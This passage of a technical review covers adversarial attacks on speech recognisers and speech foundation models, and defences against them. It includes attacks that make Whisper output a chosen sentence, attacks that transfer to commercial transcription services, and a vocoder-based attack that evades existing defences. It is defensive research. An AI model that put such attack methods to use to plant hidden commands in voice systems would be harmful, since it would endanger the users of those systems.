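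Whisper's encoder learns only from what the log-mel spectrogram keeps, so two different recordings with the same spectrogram still give it identical input. Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the audio samples directly. The first layers of wav2vec 2.0 compute 512 numbers for every 320 new samples, so they need not lose information as mel bands do. Each set of numbers still covers 25 milliseconds, the usual length of a hand-designed frame.

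These networks learn mainly from recordings without transcripts, by predicting hidden stretches of speech from the sound around them. After this stage, called self-supervised pretraining, developers fine-tune the networks on transcribed speech. According to the review *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025), HuBERT's prediction targets can be groups of similar MFCCs. Hand-designed features can therefore shape what a network learns even if it never receives them as input.

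To produce discrete tokens, a system replaces the vector for each short stretch of speech with the nearest entry in a learned list, as neural codecs do. A language model then processes the entry numbers much as it processes words. With 500 entries and 50 tokens a second, speech takes about 450 bits a second, compared with 256,000 for an ordinary 16-bit recording. According to the same review, researchers first favoured such tokens in speech recognition because they save computation and filter out irrelevant information. An adversarial perturbation is also irrelevant information, so tokens look promising as a defence.

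### Whisper in noise and under attack

Whisper, which OpenAI trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, copes very well with ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it also resists an attacker who has its weights. They used 75 LibriSpeech recordings to compare it with a SpeechBrain recogniser trained only on LibriSpeech. The table shows the WER of that recogniser and of the multilingual Whisper models.

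| Recogniser | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, white noise is as powerful as the speech. Whisper large made about as many errors in this noise as under the 40-decibel attack, although the attack's optimised perturbation had only one ten-thousandth of the noise's power.

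Whisper small and the SpeechBrain model are similar in size and accuracy on clean audio. Whisper small made far fewer errors in white noise, but the two did almost equally badly under attack. Whisper's large and varied training set evidently made it tolerant of noise but not resistant to attack. Larger Whisper models did better in both tests. All the Whisper models take the same kind of log-mel input, so the improvement came from the recognition model and its training.

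Olivier and Raj also made Whisper output a sentence they chose. This worked on 53% to 100% of 17 recordings, depending on the model. The figures for the larger multilingual models should be read with some caution, because the paper counts only successes above 30 decibels but reports an average of 26.6 for Whisper large.

A learned system can also have weak points unrelated to its features. Multilingual Whisper predicts the language before it transcribes. Perturbations at 45 decibels that changed only this prediction raised the WER of Whisper medium above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian.

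### Networks that take the raw waveform

Speech models that learn their features instead of using a hand-designed front end are still vulnerable. In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) attached simple classifiers to wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a similar encoder, WavLM. The classifiers correctly identified keywords in 94% to 96% of clean recordings. Attacks at 30 decibels by someone with full access to the system reduced this to 6% to 8%. Accuracy at identifying speakers fell below 1%.

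The best direct comparison with log-mel input comes from Nafez and colleagues, who also attacked the public models behind their TransferBreaker experiments. Over the three languages, WER averaged 143% and 148% for two Whisper models, 115% for wav2vec 2.0, and 137% for MMS, a larger Meta model of the same type as wav2vec 2.0. Invented words inflate these rates, so the differences between them are a poor measure of how much of the original sentence survived. In the tests of neural codecs as a defence, which used much smaller perturbations, a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser made far fewer errors than a small Whisper model. Raw-waveform input may help somewhat against very weak perturbations, but the two recognisers also differed in size, training and output method.

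### Discrete tokens

Replacing a vector with the nearest entry in a list removes some small changes and magnifies others. Suppose the entries are 10 and 20. Raising a value from 12 to 14 leaves the nearest entry at 10, but raising it from 14.9 to 15.1 changes the entry to 20. An attacker can look for perturbations that push many values across the boundaries between entries.

Ordinary noise also changes tokens. *Efficient Extraction of Noise-Robust Discrete Units from Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2024) adds a small denoising network to keep tokens stable in noisy and echoing rooms, but it does not cover adversarial attacks.

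In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested tokenizers, the programs that produce these tokens, against noise and attacks. Their attack, T-SemAttack, searches for a perturbation that makes an encoder's representation of the speech as different as possible from the original, rather than one that produces a particular transcription. It penalises sound above the masking threshold. The attack changed 99.9% of the tokens from one tokenizer, while random noise of the same power changed 56%. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of damage, because a recogniser can often still recognise the words after random noise has changed half the tokens.

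The researchers therefore also trained a small language model to recognise spoken commands from each tokenizer's output. The table gives its scores, where higher is better.

| Tokenizer | Clean | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken, before choosing tokens | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| StableToken, after choosing tokens | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |
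| ROSETok, trained on noisy speech | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, also trained on attacks | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken withstands noise, as intended, but fails badly under attack. Converting its vectors to tokens lowered the score in every condition, so the discrete tokens gave no protection in this test.

ROSETok is Zhang and colleagues' own design. During training, its encoder receives noisy speech and learns to match the representation that Whisper's encoder computes from the clean recording. Its clean score is about four points below StableToken's, a small loss for much better results under attack. However, the attack's perturbations were computed on other encoders. The reported scores therefore do not measure how well ROSETok would resist an adaptive attacker, who would include it in the search.

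### From no transfer to frequent transfer

Abdullah and colleagues' claim that optimisation attacks almost never transfer rests on an experiment they ran for the 2020 survey. They trained copies of DeepSpeech with the same design and data, some even with the same random seed. They then computed about 257,000 adversarial recordings on some copies and played them to others. None of the recordings made another copy return the chosen sentence. The researchers attribute this to tiny random differences in how graphics processors carry out the training.

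Perturbations could transfer when the attacker chose a much less ambitious target. When the target was the second most likely transcription of the original sentence, 6.5% of the quieter perturbations and 40% of the louder ones transferred.

These tests counted only transcriptions that exactly matched the target sentence, so they do not measure how often a perturbation caused other errors. Every copy of DeepSpeech computed its features the same way, so the tests also show that sharing a hand-designed front end is not enough for targeted optimisation attacks to transfer.

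Two years later, the survey's lead author co-wrote *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), which showed that targeted attacks transfer well between self-supervised models. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj computed perturbations for 85 recordings on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, using a third model to decide when to stop, and tested the altered recordings on 12 other recognisers at an average of 30 decibels. The table shows results for six of these recognisers. Its last column is 100% minus the WER against the attacker's text, so a high value means the attack worked.

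| Recogniser | Self-supervised pretraining | Clean WER | Success with target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, extra large | Same 60,000 hours as the attacker's main models | 1.8% | 80.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | 960 hours of LibriSpeech | 2.3% | 50.7% |
| WavLM, base | The 60,000 hours and other speech | 2.9% | 21.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0, large | Common Voice, a different collection | 7.7% | 19.7% |
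| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 2.3% | 6.5% |
| Speech2Text | None | 3.5% | 7.3% |

All eight self-supervised recognisers in the test also had a WER of at least 100% against the correct text. Even the other four had WERs of 63% to 91%, so untargeted attacks transferred much more widely than one might expect from the survey's experiment.

The recognisers without self-supervised pretraining also differ in architecture and input, which could have explained the gap. Olivier and colleagues therefore trained wav2vec 2.0 models from scratch on transcribed speech alone. Attacks transferred between wav2vec 2.0 models with different pretraining but the same amount of fine-tuning reproduced 25% to 47% of the target characters. Attacks transferred between a pretrained model and one trained from scratch reproduced at most about 11%, in either direction. Two unrelated sentences share 15% to 20% of their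 characters by this measure, so 11% indicates no success. The models trained from scratch were less accurate, but pretrained models with similarly high error rates were still vulnerable to transferred attacks.

Their explanation is that pretrained models have more learned features in common. Speech contains many redundant clues to each word, and a recogniser trained only to transcribe can rely on any sufficient set of them, so two recognisers may use different sets. A network that has to predict hidden parts of the sound needs most of the clues, so two such networks will overlap more. A targeted attack needs a lot of overlap to transfer, because it has to control every word. When the attack only had to add the word "But" to the start of the correct sentence, 18% of attacks transferred even between recognisers without pretraining. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not measure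 the overlap.

Zhang and colleagues found more direct signs of a shared weakness. They compared the gradients of several encoders and extracted the direction the encoders shared most. In a test on 30 recordings, perturbing the audio along this direction alone gave HuBERT a WER of 155%, compared with 192% for the full attack and 26% for the attack with the shared direction removed.

T-SemAttack also transferred to commercial services. On English recordings, it raised the WER of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe from 2.2% to 46.1% and that of the Chinese company iFlytek's service from 3.6% to 49.6%. The WER of Qwen3-ASR, one of the most accurate open recognisers, rose from 2.4% to 27.4%. With random noise slightly louder than the attack, all three stayed below 7%.

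The perturbation was easy to hear, at 16 decibels below the speech, or about a fortieth of its power. Twenty listeners rated the sound quality 3.0 out of 5 but judged the words well preserved. Zhang and colleagues say they aimed for usable audio rather than an imperceptible change.

They attribute the transfer partly to encoders sharing mel-band input, but HuBERT takes raw samples, so shared input cannot be the whole explanation. In HuBERT's first layer, the representation of the adversarial audio was still close to that of the clean recording, with a similarity of 0.88 (1 means the same direction), but by the last layer the similarity had fallen to 0.08. Most of the damage therefore arose well after the stage that replaces hand-designed features.

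### How a popular encoder becomes a common weakness

If many companies build on the same public encoder, it can give attackers a common target, as MFCCs once did. Many developers already build on Whisper's encoder.

Fine-tuning changes an encoder's weights only slightly, so an attack built on the public encoder is likely to transfer to a private model fine-tuned from it. Suppose again that a recogniser's decision depends on the sum of 10,000 values, with each value weighted by +1 or −1. An attacker who knows the public weights can change every value by 0.01 in the most harmful direction and move the sum by 100. If fine-tuning flips the sign of a tenth of the weights, the same perturbation still moves the private model's sum by 80. In an independently trained model with unrelated weights, most of the changes cancel out and the sum typically moves by about 1.

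Abdullah and colleagues anticipated this exception in their survey. An earlier attack computed on Kaldi had worked on iFlytek's service, and they suspected that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same Kaldi model.

Nafez and colleagues' TransferBreaker experiments confirm that the exception matters. The next table gives each public model's WER, averaged over the three languages, with ordinary fine-tuning and with TransferBreaker.

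| Public model | Input | Clean, ordinary | Attacked, ordinary | Clean, TransferBreaker | Attacked, TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | Log-mel | 15.6% | 93.4% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | Log-mel | 15.7% | 83.4% | 16.9% | 26.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Raw waveform | 18.3% | 100.4% | 22.4% | 31.4% |
| MMS | Raw waveform | 15.9% | 93.1% | 18.5% | 26.4% |

Learning from the raw waveform gave no protection against transferred attacks, and it did not reduce the accuracy lost to the defence. On clean speech, TransferBreaker caused 16% to 22% more errors for the raw-waveform models and 8% to 14% more for Whisper, although the models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the input.

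The researchers fine-tuned Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech. Increasing the data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the WER under attack by only 4 or 5 percentage points, and it remained around 82%. A company therefore can't rely on keeping its fine-tuned weights secret to protect its model from attack.

A shared learned encoder is worse than shared MFCCs in one respect, because it can let targeted optimisation attacks transfer between systems. A shared front end alone did not let them transfer in the DeepSpeech experiment. Systems built on Whisper share both a log-mel front end and trained weights, so signal-processing and optimisation attacks may both transfer between them.

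### Attacks made from learned features

Learned features can also help an attacker get past existing defences. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the features that WavLM computes from a recording, then used a neural vocoder to turn the altered features back into speech. Defenders have used vocoders to remove perturbations, but this attack uses one to produce the adversarial audio. The attack used gradients from only the Whisper small model.

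The table compares this feature-vocoder attack with two attacks that add a perturbation to the waveform, one of which was designed to transfer between models. All figures are WERs for versions of Whisper small on English speech, and the attacker did not account for the defences.

| Defence | Clean | Standard waveform attack | Waveform attack designed to transfer | Feature-vocoder attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
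| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, four versions | 5.7–5.9% | 8.1–9.8% | 30.3–39.1% | 67.2–71.3% |
| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 70.9% |

Defences hardly weakened the feature-vocoder attack, though it was not especially strong against the undefended recogniser. Adversarial training worked well against the standard waveform attack but gave almost no protection against speech rebuilt by the vocoder, and it caused at least 20% more errors on clean speech.

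A likely reason is that those defences are designed for small changes to each sample. A vocoder generates a new waveform, and even a faithful copy can differ from the original at nearly every sample. Limits on perturbation size don't cover such changes. Training on rebuilt speech might help, but Liao and colleagues did not test this.

The attack also transferred to larger and different recognisers, with a WER of 53.0% for Whisper large, 39.8% for a HuBERT recogniser and 42.1% for wav2vec 2.0. To check whether the vocoder itself was causing the errors, Liao and colleagues removed the goal of misleading the recogniser from the search, and the WER was 6.6%.

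Ten volunteers could still understand the speech, transcribing it with a WER of 5.5%, and they judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals. In a preliminary test through a loudspeaker and smartphones, the recognizer's WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean recordings played the same way. That test used 100 sentences from three speakers indoors, so it shows that the attack can work over the air but not how reliably.

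### Repairing an encoder once for many uses

Sharing an encoder could also help defenders, because one repair would apply to every system built on it. Mousavi and colleagues continued training each encoder on unlabelled speech so that small perturbations changed its representations less, while its representations of clean speech stayed close to the originals. They did this before choosing any task, then trained classifiers on each repaired encoder using only clean recordings.

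For wav2vec 2.0, keyword-spotting accuracy under attack rose from 5.5% to 62.2%, while accuracy on clean audio fell from 95.2% to 93.7%. Adjusting the classifier to leave more room between the keywords raised accuracy under attack to 67.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.3%. The attacker knew the defence and had full access to the system, so these results are more convincing than those for ROSETok.

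When the researchers stabilised only the last layer, accuracy under attack was 38.2%, because the classifier also used earlier layers that remained easy to disturb. A developer who repairs a public encoder therefore has to protect every layer that its users may rely on.

TransferBreaker similarly penalizes changes in internal representations, but for transcription. Across nine combinations of model and language, adding the penalty lowered the average WER under attack from 31.4% to 28.4% and left the average clean WER at 19.6%. Learned features can therefore be made more stable without reducing clean accuracy, although most of TransferBreaker's protection came from adversarial training, which did reduce it.

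Mousavi and colleagues tested only classification, which is much easier than transcribing a sentence. Even on classification, adversarially training the whole system for the specific task gave 82.9% accuracy under attack, about 15 points more than their reusable encoder. The fully trained system's accuracy on clean audio was 91.0%.

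## What a guarantee of robustness would require

An attacker who wants a voice assistant to open a door can play a recording of someone saying "open the door". Eisenhofer and colleagues, who built the Dompteur filters, conclude that no recogniser can block every attack without also refusing ordinary speech. A guarantee of robustness therefore has to specify which changes to the audio it covers.

No front end can make an accurate recogniser resist every perturbation. Let x be a recording of a question about the weather and c a clear recording of the attacker's command. The perturbation δ = c − x turns x into c, so an accurate recogniser must return the command. The attacker can also play a mixture, (1 − t)·x + t·c. The recogniser returns the question at t = 0 and the command at t = 1, so the transcription has to change somewhere in between. Redesigning the front end can only move that point.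 Ideally, the recogniser would start to return the command only when a listener could hear it.

Eisenhofer and colleagues don't rely on secrecy to protect a recogniser, because attackers can build an approximate copy of a hidden model and attack the copy. A guarantee should therefore hold even if the attacker knows everything about the recogniser.

### How randomised smoothing works

Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation within a stated set changes the output, including perturbations that no search has found. A test shows only that a particular search for harmful perturbations failed, which is why gradient masking can make a weak defence look strong.

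Exact proofs of robustness are difficult for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed a method that works with classifiers of any size or design. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every sample of the input and runs the classifier on the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most common answer.

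Suppose the classifier gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the smoothed answer. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

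The proof works because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the classifier must give mostly the same answers. In the worst case, the boundary between the two answers is flat and at right angles to the shift. The probability of the original answer then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where δ is the perturbation, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If p_A is 0.9, the probability falls to one half when ‖δ‖ is 1.28σ.

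With a noise level of 0.01, on a scale where samples run from −1 to 1, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.005 × 2.563, or about 0.0128. A five-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has 80,000 samples. A perturbation of this size spread evenly over them changes each sample by 0.0128/√80,000, or about 0.000045, which is about one and a half times the smallest step in a 16-bit recording. If the speech has a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.05, the perturbation is about 61 decibels below it.

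The random noise in this example is only 14 decibels below the speech, so the recogniser must work in loud noise to get a guarantee against extremely quiet perturbations. Perturbations at 40 decibels, which were enough to mislead Whisper, have about 120 times the power that the guarantee allows. Covering them with the same probabilities would require a σ of about 0.11, more than twice the amplitude of the speech. Even if the recogniser were more certain, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the guarantee would improve only from 61 to 53 decibels.

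The guarantee weakens as recordings get longer. For a recording four times as long, the same radius allows a perturbation 6 decibels quieter relative to the speech. Cohen and colleagues expected smoothing to suit high-resolution images because they remain recognisable under stronger noise. Longer recordings have no such advantage for transcription, because they contain more words and each must remain recognisable under the noise.

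Cohen and colleagues also proved that no formula using only the two probabilities can guarantee robustness to larger perturbations. A recogniser may well resist them, but proving it would require knowing more about the network. In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of ordinary images and provably right on 49% under any perturbation of up to 0.5. With σ = 1, it was right on 44% and provably right on 12% under any perturbation of up to 3.

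In practice nobody knows the exact probabilities. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, describes the usual solution, which is to estimate them from many noisy copies and use cautious confidence bounds in the formula. The resulting proof has a small, known chance of being wrong, often one in a thousand.

Smoothing works with any front end, but the choice of features could still affect the guarantee. Features that help a recogniser cope with random noise would increase p_A or allow a larger σ. Noise-robust designs such as PNCC, which have not resisted attacks particularly well on their own, might therefore be more useful in a smoothed recogniser.

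### Changes that fall outside the guarantee

Many changes that listeners ignore are far too large for the set in the example.

| Change to the waveform | Speech power relative to the change |
|---|---|
| Largest change covered in the example | 61 dB |
| Turning the volume up by 1% | 40 dB |
| Delaying a 500 Hz tone by one sample | 14 dB |
| Reversing the four-sample frame (1, 2, 0, 0) | −3 dB |
| Changing the sign of every sample | −6 dB |

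The guarantee doesn't cover a 1% change in volume or reversing the waveform's sign, though nobody would notice either. The Kenansville attack, which removes weak components of speech, and an attack that rebuilds the speech with a vocoder both make changes far outside the set of changes it covers, yet people can still understand the words.

Extending a robustness guarantee to a larger set of audio changes would not protect against distorted commands. Window reversal works as an attack because the recogniser still returns the command when people can no longer understand it. A guarantee that the output stays the same under window reversal would therefore guarantee that the attack succeeds. Protection would instead require proof that the recogniser stops returning the command once the speech is unintelligible.

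A developer could instead add the noise to the features, but this gives a different guarantee, as Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) show in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*. Smoothing covers perturbations in the space where the noise is added. The log-mel transform is neither linear nor reversible, so a radius in feature space does not correspond to any single radius for the waveform. When they classified environmental sounds, smoothing the features certified 68.4% of recordings and smoothing the waveform certified 65.5%. These percentages refer to different sets of changes, so the higher one does not show that smoothing the features is safer.

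A set of waveforms defined by their features is a poor match for hidden perturbations. It includes every waveform with nearly the same features as the original, even if listeners hear something quite different. But it can exclude a waveform with an inaudible change in a quiet, masked band, because the logarithm turns that change into a large difference in the features.

### Extending smoothing to transcripts

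Unlike a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list, a speech recogniser can return any sentence. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so a majority vote among the transcripts was almost useless.

They voted on each word instead, using ROVER, a program designed to combine the output of several recognisers. ROVER lines up the transcripts and picks the most common word at each position. Suppose three noisy copies give "burn the light off", "turn a light off" and "turn the night off". No two transcripts agree, but the vote returns "turn the light off", which none of the copies produced.

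In addition, Olivier and Raj either trained the recogniser on noisy speech or passed each noisy copy through a denoising filter. The table shows the word error rate (WER) on LibriSpeech without any attack.

| Recogniser and method | No added noise | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, unchanged | 9.7% | 27% | 63% |
| With a majority vote over 100 transcripts | – | 27% | 69% |
| With a word vote over 16 transcripts | – | 20% | 50% |
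| With denoising and a word vote | – | 14% | 26% |
| With training on noise and a word vote | – | 9% | 12% |
| Espresso, unchanged | 5.7% | 12% | 35% |
| With denoising and a word vote | – | 8.1% | 15% |

After training on noise, DeepSpeech 2 lost no accuracy at the lower noise level and about two percentage points at the higher one. It lost more on the 100 recordings used for the attacks, where its word error rate rose from 8% to 14% at the higher noise level. The denoising filter needs no retraining but reduces accuracy much more.

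The results under attack come from tests and do not prove robustness. The attacker knew the defence, averaged the gradient over 16 noisy copies and used an identity gradient for the denoising filter. To make DeepSpeech 2 return a chosen sentence, the attack needed a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels without the defence, 14 with training at σ = 0.01 and 8 with training at σ = 0.02, where a listener would easily hear the noise.

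Olivier and Raj overstate the defence's success against untargeted attacks when they describe it as successful against all attacks with inaudible noise. An untargeted attack at 35 decibels raised the WER of the model trained at σ = 0.02 from 14% to 34%, or about one wrong word in three, compared with 63% for the undefended model.

A guarantee for transcripts is provably possible. The proof reduces transcription to a yes-or-no test of whether the word error rate (WER) against a fixed sentence is below a chosen limit k. If a share p of noisy copies of the audio passes this test, and p is above one half, then more than half will still pass under any perturbation smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the added Gaussian noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

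With a limit of 20%, this guarantee allows one wrong word in a six-word command, such as "on" instead of "off". A stricter limit would rule out that mistake, but fewer noisy copies would meet it, and p could easily fall below one half.

Olivier and Raj never computed the guarantee for a recording. They estimated that doing so would take tens of thousands of transcriptions per sentence, which was infeasible with their recognisers and graphics card. The 16 copies they used for voting are far too few. Even if all 16 met the limit, this would show only that p is at least 65%, at the usual one-in-a-thousand risk of error. With σ = 0.01, the radius would then be 0.004, less than a third of the radius in the example. Later papers, including Park and colleagues', count this work as certified speech recognition, although it provides only the formula for a certificate.

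### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently computed certificates for simpler speech tasks. Park and colleagues certified a small network that sorts one-second recordings into 12 keyword classes. They used 10,000 noisy copies of each of 5,074 recordings and scaled all recordings to the same loudness. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of recordings that the smoothed network classified correctly with a proven radius above zero.

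| Noise added for smoothing | Certified accuracy | Median perturbation covered |
|---|---|---|
| 52 dB below the speech | 92.3% | 84 dB below |
| 46 dB below | 92.6% | 78 dB below |
| 40 dB below | 92.7% | 72 dB below |
| 34 dB below | 92.1% | 66 dB below |

These proofs apply to the waveform, but they cover only extremely quiet perturbations. The method could probably cover louder ones on this task, because accuracy hardly fell as the noise increased. The median radius was also the largest that 10,000 noisy copies can establish, so for at least half of the recordings, all the copies gave the same result.

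Processing the waveform after noise is added also affects the guarantee. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1, certified accuracy fell from 92.3% to 80.1% at the lowest noise level. They had scaled the speech to a typical amplitude of 1, so clipping also cut off many of the speech's peaks. The proof remained valid, but only for the classifier with clipping, so a developer who deployed the classifier without clipping could not rely on it.

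*Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) adapted smoothing to speaker recognition systems that compare a voice with stored examples. It certified one network that takes mel spectrograms and another that learns its filters from the waveform, so the method does not depend on hand-designed features. But each guarantee applies to one recording and does not carry over to a new recording of the same person.

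Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, studied an agent that listens and speaks at the same time. A neural codec converts the user's speech into codes, and the agent replies without transcribing it. The researchers added noise to the codec's internal representation just before it chose the codes, varying the strength of the noise by direction to match how speech normally varies around each code.

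They proved that 47% of the agent's decisions would not change under perturbations of up to 0.5 in this internal representation. A decision here is one of nine kinds of response, so the exact words could still change. With 1,000 noisy copies, the largest radius they could prove was 0.616. They estimate that this corresponds to sound 26 decibels below the masking threshold, quieter than any of the attacks they demonstrated. The estimate is not part of the proof because it relies on measurements of how strongly the codec reacts to small changes in the audio.

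The more impressive figures are for a different version of the agent, trained with noise but running without it. Attacks meant to force a chosen reply succeeded 91.7% of the time on the original agent, 19.4% after ordinary adversarial training, and 8.3% on the version trained with noise. That version's clean WER, measured by transcribing its speech with Whisper, was only slightly higher than the original's, at 7.7% compared with 7.4%.

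The attacker knew the defence, but computed gradients as if the codec's choice of codes left its input unchanged. Prescott and colleagues found that this kind of search can miss many successful perturbations when a neural codec protects a recogniser. The search clearly worked on the original agent, but a smoother approximation might have found more attacks on the trained one.

### The lack of an accepted measure of perception

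Even with a large radius, a proof's usefulness would depend on how well its measure of perturbation size matches human hearing. The signal-to-noise ratio ignores masking. Masking thresholds, which Shamsaie and Modarressi calculate with the same MPEG-1 model as Dompteur, match hearing more closely but are only estimates.

A masking threshold also indicates only whether someone can hear an added sound. A user who depends on correct transcripts needs protection from any change that leaves the words intelligible, even if it is audible. Someone worried about hidden commands needs to know whether a listener would hear the command itself. A threshold can fail badly even at judging audibility. If the sign of a speech waveform is reversed, the difference between the two versions is stronger than the speech and far above any masking threshold, but they sound the same.

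Masking is also hard to combine with smoothing, because masking sets a separate limit for each frequency at each moment, whereas smoothing limits the total size of the change. If a perturbation may reach 1 in each of 80,000 directions, its total size can reach √80,000, or about 283. A guarantee with a radius of 1 would stay within the limits but miss most of the permitted perturbations. One with a radius of 283 would also have to cover changes in a single direction that are far above the masking threshold. Shamsaie and Modarressi shaped the noise they used in training to follow that threshold, but their guarantee still limits only a weighted total.

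A perfect measure is unlikely, since Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance that always agrees with meaning is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Standard listening tests would be more realistic. Researchers could test separately whether people notice the change, understand the original words and hear the attacker's command. These tests would make defences easier to compare but could not supply the mathematical set that a proof needs.

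Another option is to name a set of realistic changes and estimate how often they cause an error. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) did this for a synthetic-speech detector in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*. They applied randomly chosen changes to 300 recordings and calculated an upper limit on the detector's probability of error for each recording. The limit was below one in a thousand for 98% of recordings with low-pass filtering, about 35% with background noise, and 8% with room echoes.

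This approach handles changes that are far too large for smoothing, but it assumes the changes are random, while an attacker would look for the rare one that works. Its limits on error rates can also be much higher than the true rates, so a poor result does not prove the detector is bad.

### Checking for a live speaker

A developer can also leave the features unchanged and use liveness detection, which checks whether a live person is speaking. Its major advantage is that it can stop an attacker from playing the undistorted command, which no change of features can do. It could also reject distorted commands and hidden perturbations played through a loudspeaker, even if the developer doesn't know how the attacker made them.

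The check doesn't change the transcription of audio it accepts, so clean accuracy stays the same for those recordings. However, it can wrongly reject harmless audio or miss an attack. If a household gives 20 commands a day and the check wrongly rejects 2% of them, a command would be refused every two or three days, even if the household never faced an attack. One way to reduce these refusals is to run the check only before sensitive actions, such as unlocking a door. With one such command a day, a false rejection would occur about once every 50 days.

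The detector can also miss attacks. If it misses 10% of attempts and its errors are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Locking the function after a few failed attempts would reduce that chance, but would also let an attacker lock out the owner.

Kushnir and colleagues' results show that a related check can depend heavily on the detector's training data. Their detector distinguishes synthetic from human speech. This differs from detecting a live speaker, because a replayed recording of a real person contains human speech but no live speaker. For six speech synthesisers, the upper limits on the share of synthetic speech accepted as human ranged from 14% to 52%. After further training on samples from the same synthesisers, the limits ranged from 6% to 27%. Even then, the evidence for five of the six fell short of the confidence level the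 researchers had set.

A system can defeat old recordings by asking the speaker to repeat a random phrase, but this defense is weaker against voice-cloning programs, which can produce any phrase in the owner's voice. For the cloning program F5, the average limit on the detector's error was 42%, and further training lowered it only to 35%. For XTTS-v2, the average limit was 1.5% even before that training, perhaps because the detector's original training data already included some XTTS-v2 output.

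Liveness detection is also unsuitable for some applications. A service that transcribes podcasts or stored calls has to accept recordings. In voice control, a strict check would exclude people who have lost their voice and speak through a synthesiser.

At home, an attacker could play a perturbation while the owner is giving a command. The microphone would record both sounds, and a detector that checks only for a live speaker would correctly find one. The detector could reject audio that also contains sound from a loudspeaker, but then the assistant would stop working whenever the television was on.
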